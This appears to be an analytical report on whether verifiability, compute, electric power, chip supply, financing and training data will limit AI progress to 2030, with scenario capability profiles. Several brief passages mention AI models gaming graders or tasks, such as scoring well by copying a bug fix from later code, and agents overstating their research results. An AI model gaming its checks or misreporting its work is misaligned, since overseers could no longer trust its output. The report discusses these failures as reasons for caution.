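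In the strongest of these results, the model's success can be checked objectively, such as by whether a proof checker accepts the proof or the attacker gets into the server. Reinforcement learning depends on such feedback. It works best when scoring takes little time and few resources and is hard to fool, because the model must learn from many scored attempts.

A briefing on pension reform is hard to verify. An expert might need an hour to grade each draft, a second expert might disagree, and it might take twenty years to learn whether the reform works. Developers can have another model do the grading, but then training rewards whatever that model rates highly, whether or not it is good. Hobbs and colleagues therefore expect the fastest progress where answers are easiest to verify, as in mathematics, and warn that AI could remain limited to narrow forms of reasoning if the gains don't spread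 to other domains.

A single domain can contain both verifiable and open-ended tasks. In mathematics, proving a conjecture is verifiable, but choosing which conjecture deserves a year's work is open-ended. In software, code can pass every test and still be hard for colleagues to maintain. A single score for such a domain will tend to reflect the verifiable tasks, so it is safer to score the two kinds separately.

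In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) instead propose that AI is uneven because its training lacks a signal for certain brain functions. These functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. A published paper, for instance, shows the argument that worked but rarely how its author realised that an earlier one was failing. The functions they list include metacognition, lifelong learning, social and common-sense reasoning, and abductive reasoning (finding the most likely explanation for something). If they are right, better grading of finished work won't be enough to fix the weak domains. They also present evidence that current benchmarks largely don't measure these functions, so a profile built from benchmark scores would make AI look more evenly capable than it is.

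### Whether the gains carry over to open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They are not general sceptics of AI, since they expect it to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The research results above fit their description well, as does a finding reported by Hobbs and colleagues that gains from training models to reason appear to generalise less than gains from pretraining.

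Narayanan had earlier debated the underlying question with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle the odd cases that come up in real work, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks, which is slow. Cotra asked whether models might instead use games, code and other simulated settings, where data is easy to collect, to learn how to learn, and then apply that skill elsewhere. Narayanan agreed that this was the kind of thing to watch for. Experiments could settle part of their disagreement by measuring how much training on checkable tasks improves a model at work it has never practised.

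The best evidence that AI can do well on work a program can't score comes from tests in which people judge the output. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of digital tasks from 44 occupations, including industrial engineers and nurses. A program could not have scored most of this work. Expert graders rated the leading AI system's output as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time, which is close to parity. However, the tasks were precisely specified, and deciding what the task should be is often the hardest part of open-ended work. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that AI can do well without a clear brief.

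Developers may not need the gains to carry over by themselves. The Government Office for Science notes that they could also find suitable reward signals for tasks that are hard to verify. AISI's tests suggest how this might work. AISI had a model score protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, against a ten-point rubric, then tried some of them in a real laboratory to check the scores. A developer could use a similar arrangement for training, though it would be slower and easier to game than a proof checker. It would also need experts who agree on what belongs in the rubric. They can probably agree for laboratory protocols, but it is much harder to see how they would for foreign policy.

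There is good evidence of a gap between the two kinds of task, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing, because open-ended work has no measured rate of progress to compare with the time horizon's. Since the evidence doesn't settle how far the gains will carry over to open-ended work, a scenario set should include futures in which they largely do and futures in which they largely don't.

### A profile for today and two for 2030

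In their four main scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the domains keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Each scenario also has two variants, in which some domains are stronger or weaker than in the main version.

| Main scenario | Variant | Difference from the main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | AI as a Narrow Tool | Problem solving +1 |
| Progress Stalls | Simple AI Agents | Metacognition +1 |
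| Progress Slows | Simple Robots | Manipulation and robotic intelligence +1 |
| Progress Slows | Socially-Limited AI | Social interaction −1 |
| Progress Continues | Forgetful AI | Social interaction, problem solving and knowledge −1 |
| Progress Continues | Digital-Only AI | Vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence −1 |
| Progress Accelerates | Artificial General Intelligence | Manipulation and robotic intelligence +1, so every score is 5 |
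| Progress Accelerates | Superintelligence | Above 5 in seven domains, and 5 in the two robotic ones |

The two variants of Progress Continues are a good worked example because both assume rapid progress and differ only in where it happens. The first column of scores in the next table shows the OECD's ratings for November 2024. The December 2026 scores are an illustrative attempt to apply the OECD's level descriptions to the evidence above. The 2030 scores come from Hobbs and colleagues, who call them hypothetical.

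| Domain | Nov 2024 | Dec 2026 (illustrative) | 2030, Digital-Only AI (illustrative) | 2030, Forgetful AI (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
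| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Several of the scores for today are debatable. Problem solving gets a 3 despite the mathematical results, because level 4 requires AI to identify the problem in a complex social setting. Metacognition rises to 3 because agents now plan and check week-long tasks, but the overstated research write-ups are a reason not to score it higher. Knowledge stays at 3 because level 4 requires lasting learning from experience. Driverless taxis could justify a 3 for robotic intelligence, though they are specialised systems and the rest of robotics lags behind.

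The scores in each 2030 column add up to 30, compared with 25 for today, so the two scenarios would look identical if only their averages were reported. Digital-Only AI requires no further physical progress, but it does require improvement in every cognitive domain except language, where the score is already 4. Forgetful AI requires better robots and vision, while AI remains weak at lasting learning.

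In Digital-Only AI, a home care company could use software to plan visits, keep records, answer relatives' emails and learn the company's procedures on the job, but people would still do all the lifting and washing. The company would need fewer office staff but as many carers as before. In Forgetful AI, robots could do some of the physical work in cluttered, changing homes. They would tend to fail where the job depends on remembering what they had learned about a client, so the company would still need people who know its clients well.

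Forgetful AI also shows why a writer can't set the nine scores independently. Hobbs and colleagues lowered the scores for social interaction and problem solving along with knowledge, because relationships depend on remembering people and solving harder problems depends on remembering context. Likewise, a writer who raises robotic intelligence to 4 but leaves vision at 3 has to explain how the robot finds its way around.

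## Testing whether compute will limit progress

Both 2030 profiles in the last section assume that AI keeps improving quickly. Much of the improvement so far has come from training models with more compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This growth can't continue indefinitely, so a scenario writer needs some idea of what would slow it first and how much warning there would be.

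### What goes into a training run

The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. If they run at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is:

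100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 17 times the compute probably used to train GPT-4, and somewhat less than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run whose size is publicly known.

A developer who wants a run 100 times larger can't gain much from higher utilisation or longer training. Perfect utilisation would multiply total compute by only 2.5, and a run of a year or more would produce a model built on outdated methods. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's speed, but a developer can do that only once. The rest has to come from more chips or better ones, which require factories, electricity and money.

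### The 2024 estimate

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that the largest technically feasible training run by the end of the decade would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, and at that rate the largest runs would reach this size in about 2030. Epoch AI therefore expected no physical limit to slow this growth before then, though it left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

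| Limit | What one developer could obtain by 2030 | Largest run this would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | Chips equal to 20–400 million H100s | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Communication delay | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

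Epoch AI expected power to bind first, followed by chips. (It also estimated a limit from data, which the next section covers.)

Epoch AI got the power figure by scaling up a known training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts (MW) including cooling and networking. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, training with 8-bit numbers by a factor of 2, and longer runs by a factor of 3, which together make a factor of 24. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

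The factor for longer runs is the easiest to doubt, because competition pushes developers to release models sooner. If runs stayed at Llama's 72 days, the same calculation would give about 17 GW.

### Electric power

Power would be the limiting factor if a developer had the money and the chips but not the electricity to run them. In October 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said the company could end up with chips in stock and no powered buildings ready for them, a remark included in Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity?*

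The obstacle to getting enough power is mainly time. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that paying for all the power plants they needed would raise AI developers' hardware costs by only about 20%, or 40% by 2030. But a new transmission line in the US typically takes about ten years, and the average wait to connect a new power plant to the grid had reached five years. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, which makes generating electricity on site attractive.

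A power shortage should be visible well in advance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for its sites to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. Satellite images and permits would therefore show by 2028 whether most of the very large sites planned for 2030 were under way.

So far, construction has kept up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 needed 300 MW, and that power needs had doubled every year since 2019. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months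 since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. Epoch AI's 6 GW figure included cooling, so it corresponds to about 5 GW of computing hardware. A single campus would reach 5 GW in late 2028 if capacity doubled every ten months, or around the end of 2029 if it doubled every 16 months. The 16-month estimate may be too pessimistic, because Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun, and a builder who starts in 2027 could still finish by 2028.

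On this evidence, enough power for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP looks attainable by 2030, but the owner would have to devote the whole campus to one run or link several sites.

### Chip manufacturing

If chips became the limit on progress, buyers would face longer waits and higher prices. In 2024 the main shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were plentiful by comparison. The 2 million H100s expected that year would have used only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. TSMC could therefore make many more AI chips by expanding packaging and making fewer phone chips. Beyond that, growth would depend on new factories, which take four to five years to build.

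Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. In 2024, Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year and each new chip to be about 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these imply that the computing capacity added would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

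That is a slowdown from roughly sixfold in 2023, but 2023 is a poor baseline because it included the rush for H100s after ChatGPT's release. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply can still jump, as it did when Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

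By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost that many. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, the total would have to reach about 100 million, which would happen during 2027 at the present pace. Chip manufacturing is therefore unlikely to prevent a run of that size by 2030, unless something interrupts supply.

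### Money

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 6 GW site in the 2024 estimate would cost $300 billion. New Carlisle has been cheaper, at about $35 billion for 1.1 GW. At that rate, a 6 GW site would cost about $190 billion. A site is used for many models over several years, so its cost is spread over many training runs.

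Most of the money comes from five large technology companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending is growing about 70% a year and the cash from their operations about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*. At those rates, spending would exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

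This makes the buildout depend on outside investors, who can change their minds quickly. Companies publish spending plans every quarter, so cutbacks would soon become public. Compute would probably keep growing for another year or two, as builders finished the sites they had already paid for.

Revenue growth is the best reason to expect investors to keep investing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, however, argues that capital has become the main bottleneck because data centres could need nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Both could be right if financing is sufficient in 2026 but runs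 short in 2029.

Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to stop growing after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $416 billion for 2025, $777 billion for 2026 and $1.1 trillion for 2027, then roughly the same amount each year to 2030. This forecast deserves some suspicion because Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January of that year to about $730 billion in July.

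Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because installed chips keep working and each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year. The table compares Vanguard's consensus with a continuation of the present trend. It starts from 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about 13 million of them added that year. The calculation is crude because it leaves out the retirement of old chips and assumes that AI's share of the five companies' spending stays the same.

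| End of year | World stock if spending follows the consensus (H100 equivalents) | World stock if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 million | 50 million |
| 2027 | 110 million | 140 million |
| 2028 | 200 million | 340 million |
| 2029 | 300 million | 860 million |
| 2030 | 440 million | 2.2 billion |

Power supply constrains the higher path. Colossus 2 uses about 0.86 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Even if the average fell to 0.4 kilowatts by 2030, 2.2 billion H100 equivalents would need about 880 GW, nearly three quarters of US generating capacity in 2024. The consensus path would need about 180 GW, close to the 156 GW that McKinsey projects data centre demand could reach. A scenario in which chip capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030 therefore needs to include a source for the electricity.

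A scenario in which compute stops growing is also hard to construct. The Government Office for Science lists limited compute among the causes of its slowest trajectory, but on the consensus path the stock of compute grows more than eightfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Even if spending halved after 2027 and stayed at that level, the stock would reach about 270 million H100 equivalents. A writer whose scenario has compute limiting AI progress would have to assume a deeper cut, or argue that progress depends on compute growing as fast as it has in the past. A later section calculates how slower growth would affect time horizons.

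### Delays inside a run and between generations

Communication delay limits how fast a model can be trained, and spending more money doesn't directly remove that limit. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of training data, so the batches must be processed one after another. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order, and chips exchange results at each layer. Larger models have more layers, so each batch takes longer. Developers can compensate by putting more data in each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra data improves the model very little.

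Distance adds to the delay when a developer links several sites. Epoch AI imagined data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where sharing the results of each batch would take about 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 1.4 × 10^16 tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, the run would use about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, or 300 times as much as the run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

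Communication delay is therefore the least likely of these limits to matter before 2030. If it did, the first sign would be falling utilisation as developers added chips to a training run. However, the estimate applies to pretraining. Reinforcement learning on long tasks adds a different delay, because a model has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it.

The time between generations of models could limit progress much sooner. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. At the largest scale, the developer would have to wait for new chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing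 it.

The delay matters because nobody knows how much a much larger model will earn. Investors would rather fund one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so a longer wait for results slows the whole sequence. On past trends, OpenAI's compute would have reached a value of a trillion dollars in about 2030. Epoch AI expected the lengthening delays to push that back to about 2035. It also said that the effect could be half as large, and that builders can sometimes move much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus site in 122 days.

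The slowdown has not yet appeared in the leading companies' spending. The forecast started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

One reason is that these companies can take over capacity that already exists. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first Colossus site, equal to about 300,000 H100s, with no construction delay. But this source of growth will run out. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies with a 20% share whose compute grows a third faster than the world total would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could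 grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year from a base of about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

The leading developers' share of world compute is worth tracking because, while it is rising, their compute can grow quickly even if growth in the world total slows.

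### How developers divide their chips

Developers use chips to train new models, run research experiments and serve users. Epoch AI has estimated that AI's power use is split about equally among the three, though the split differs between companies and over time. In 2024 most of OpenAI's compute went to neither serving users nor its main training runs, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Experiments affect the pace of research, including the research by AI itself that a later section covers.

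The 2024 feasibility estimate assumed that a developer could devote 80% of its chips to training. Epoch AI reasoned that serving a model takes about as much compute as training it. If each year's training run is four times as large as the last, the developer needs four units of compute to train the new model and one to serve the old one. If each run is only 1.5 times as large as the last, the same reasoning leaves 60% for training. Slower growth in a developer's total compute would therefore also reduce the share available for training.

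Demand from users could further reduce the compute available for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it relies on proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes. Agents add to the shortfall because they work with long records of what they have read and done, and chips produce fewer tokens per second when requests are longer. The estimated output of the same chips fell by a factor of 40, from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million, when requests grew from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

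In November, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Much of the difference came from newer chips, which have partly eased the constraint on compute.

Suppose a developer has 90 units of compute and gives 30 each to training, experiments and serving agents. A year later it has 225 units, and newer chips make each unit 1.8 times as efficient at serving agents. If demand has grown tenfold, serving everyone would take about 170 units, leaving 55 for training and experiments, fewer than the 60 they had before. If the developer kept the equal split, training would get 75 units, two and a half times as much as before, but the company could serve only about 44% of the demand. It would have to raise prices, set usage limits or steer people towards smaller models.

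Real developers have had to make this choice. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand. The hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen about 30% in 2026. Frontier models improved rapidly over the same period, so shortages for users are poor evidence that capability is about to stall.

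### The 2025 warning about reinforcement learning

A more specific argument that limits on compute would soon slow progress appeared in 2025. Hobbs and colleagues include a projection that the compute used to train models to reason would probably grow more slowly by 2026, as it approached the total compute available for training.

A use of compute that starts small can grow very fast while developers shift chips to it from other uses. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold every five months while the total stays the same, it reaches 100% in ten months. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

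METR's time horizons show no corresponding slowdown up to September 2026. Developers don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether growth in that compute slowed and other improvements made up for it, or whether it never slowed. Faster chips for running agents may have helped, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of work as serving users. The warning could still come true, but a writer can't assume that a limit on one use of compute will slow AI progress as a whole.

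### Supply shocks

All the trends above assume an uninterrupted supply of chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its most advanced factories are concentrated in Taiwan. SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory when Epoch AI wrote its 2024 estimate, is in South Korea. A war or blockade in East Asia could cut off both suppliers at once.

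A shock of this kind would stop the stock of chips from growing but would not remove the chips already installed. If all new supply ended at the close of 2027, the world would stay at about 110 million H100 equivalents instead of reaching 440 million by 2030, as on the consensus path. If new supply fell by half, the stock would still reach about 275 million. A scenario should therefore specify how much supply is lost.

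Chip sales figures would give no warning of such a shock. New chips usually go into service within about three months of delivery, so a shortage would reach data centres quickly. A cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build, so replacements started after a shock in 2027 would not be ready by 2030. Developers could still train new models on the chips they had and look for more efficient methods. They would also compete harder for existing chips, and users would probably lose access before training stopped.

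Export controls mainly change who has the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the controls, since American companies also spend far more on data centres.

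While chips are scarce, sellers who can't export to China will find buyers elsewhere, so controls on chip sales do little to reduce the world's total supply. Controls on the machines and materials that chip factories need could reduce it. A scenario with tighter controls on chip sales should therefore first widen the gap between American and Chinese developers, and should lower the global frontier only if it also includes a reason for total supply to fall. Governments or companies could also limit training deliberately, but that possibility should be covered in the design of the capability scale.

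## Testing whether data will limit progress

The largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 820 trillion tokens of text. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest training sets that any developer has disclosed.

Text is only one of the inputs that people mean by "data", and each has its own limit.

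| Kind of data | What it mainly teaches | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Public human text | Language and general knowledge | How much people have written |
| Images and video | Vision, perhaps some general knowledge | Uncertain value for other skills |
| Synthetic data (text written by models) | Much the same as the human text behind it | Variety and errors |
| Tasks with automatic scoring | Coding, mathematics, use of office software | Experts' time and quality control |
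| Specialist records, such as patient files | The work of particular professions | Privacy, ownership, slow measurement |
| Recordings of physical action | Robotics | Someone has to make each recording |

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A developer might need more examples of the same kind, better examples of the same skill, or examples of skills missing from its data. Estimates of when data will "run out" are usually based on quantity alone.

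### How much human text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. A revised version (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) moved the date to 2028. The web had grown little in between, but other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They had also shown that a model could train on the same text several times without much loss in performance, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

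The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate is 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assume that 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to use, and that repeating it in training can increase its effective size up to fivefold. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

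If use of the stock grows by the same factor every year, the time until it runs out is:

t = ln(stock ÷ current use) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Epoch AI estimates that the largest public datasets are about ten times the size of the largest training sets. *AI in 2030*, its September 2025 report, puts the growth of training sets for frontier language models at 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the text would last ln(10) ÷ ln(2.7), or about 2.3 years. Doubling the stock would extend this to only 3.0 years. The high estimate of the effective stock is ten times the low one, but this difference shifts the date when the text runs out by only 2.3 years.

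The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI finds that training datasets grow 3.7-fold a year across all language models. At that rate, a stock of data ten times the size of current datasets would last 1.8 years, compared with 5.7 years if datasets grew 1.5-fold a year.

It isn't clear that this growth has continued. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and growth of 2.7-fold a year from there would have brought the largest training sets to about 170 trillion tokens by November 2026. But *K2-Horizon* (2026), published that month, describes a family of open models trained mostly on 22 trillion tokens each, with about 15 trillion for the largest. These are not frontier models, and the leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets. Epoch AI expected growth to slow as training shifted towards reasoning, which takes less human text. Datasets could also stop growing because of a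 shortage, if developers have already used the best text and gain little from adding worse text.

### What happens when the text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate is that a single training run would use the whole stock of text by 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Progress could continue after that, because a developer can keep enlarging the model while training it on the same text.

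The scaling formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of text would limit progress. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio. Suppose a developer has compute for 2 × 10^29 FLOP but no more text, and that both exponents are one third, as in the earlier example. Putting all the extra compute into a bigger model would achieve about 85% of the reduction in loss possible with the same compute and unlimited text. The model would be nearly three times as large as the ideal one, so running it would also take more compute.

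Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gains from this approach level off at the equivalent of about 100 times more compute. Developers are unlikely to reach that point by 2030, so a scenario in which AI stalls in 2028 purely because text ran out would be hard to defend. However, Forethought thinks limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the returns to larger pretraining runs.

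Other sources could postpone the date a little. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's public images and video are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens, roughly three times the text on the indexed web. Adding all of it would delay the date by about a year and a half at 2.7-fold annual growth. Epoch AI later suggested that images and video might multiply the public stock by ten or more. A tenfold increase would add 2.3 years, provided that training on video improves the abilities developers care about. Private messages and closed social media would add about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

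A scenario writer should be careful not to count repetition as a further reserve. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes it.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can write enormous quantities of training text. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The usual objection is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarises the concern that, as developers keep adding synthetic data, performance may fall with each training cycle until the model is useless.

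Sampling is part of the cause. Synthetic text contains too many common patterns and too few rare ones, as *Future of AI Models* (2025) explains, so each generation learns a narrower version of the world. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a successor trained only on those texts can't learn about it, and neither can any later model trained the same way.

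Later work suggests that the outcome depends on whether developers keep the human text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data replaces all real data in every generation. It is no longer unavoidable when even 1% of the data is real. Developers have no reason to discard their human text, so full replacement doesn't resemble what they do.

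*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have used eight definitions. Under the strictest, a model has collapsed if it is even slightly worse than one trained on real data alone. Other definitions require a more specific failure, such as the loss of rare cases. A slightly worse model may still be worth having if the alternative is no new data.

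*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports the most useful experiments for a scenario writer, comparing more than 1,000 language models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on original text, and mixtures containing model-generated, textbook-style passages showed signs of model collapse. The experiments cover a single round of training on synthetic data, so they can't show what several rounds would do.

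Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. A data company generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, mostly by rephrasing web pages. Almost half the text in *K2-Horizon* is synthetic. Its developers left most of it unchecked, including the answers to mathematical problems, because strict checking would have removed too much variety. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean-centred model whose developers had too little good Korean text, so they generated 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens to help fill the gap.

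Model collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect a stall by 2030. A more serious limitation is that rephrasing a page adds no knowledge that the page and the model didn't already contain. Synthetic data can add more when something outside the model checks it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written, checkable problems to train its R1 reasoning model, and that the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts at them.

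### The supply of training tasks

In reinforcement learning, the supply of data depends on how many good tasks people can build rather than how much they have written. A task needs an instruction, a grader that scores the result, and usually an environment for the model to work in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026. Several gave a price of $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible for an especially complex software task.

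Environments cost extra. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 35 companies have formed to build them, and that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of a complicated product such as Slack.

These prices are low by the industry's standards. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Ignoring the cost of the environments themselves, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or 50,000 at $20,000. OpenAI's research and development compute for 2026 was projected to cost about $19 billion. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 of compute on each task over its life, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, repeated in five training runs. Mechanize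 builds such tasks, so it has an interest in persuading developers to pay for good ones, and the estimate would be lower if a developer's own tokens cost less than $15 per million. Even so, a large developer could spend several times $1 billion on tasks before that spending approached its compute costs.

The main difficulty is maintaining quality as the number of tasks grows, and money doesn't remove it. A model may earn a high score without doing the job, for example by finding the fix for a bug in a later version of the same code. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Employers also have to make sure the experts they hire aren't using a chatbot to write the tasks.

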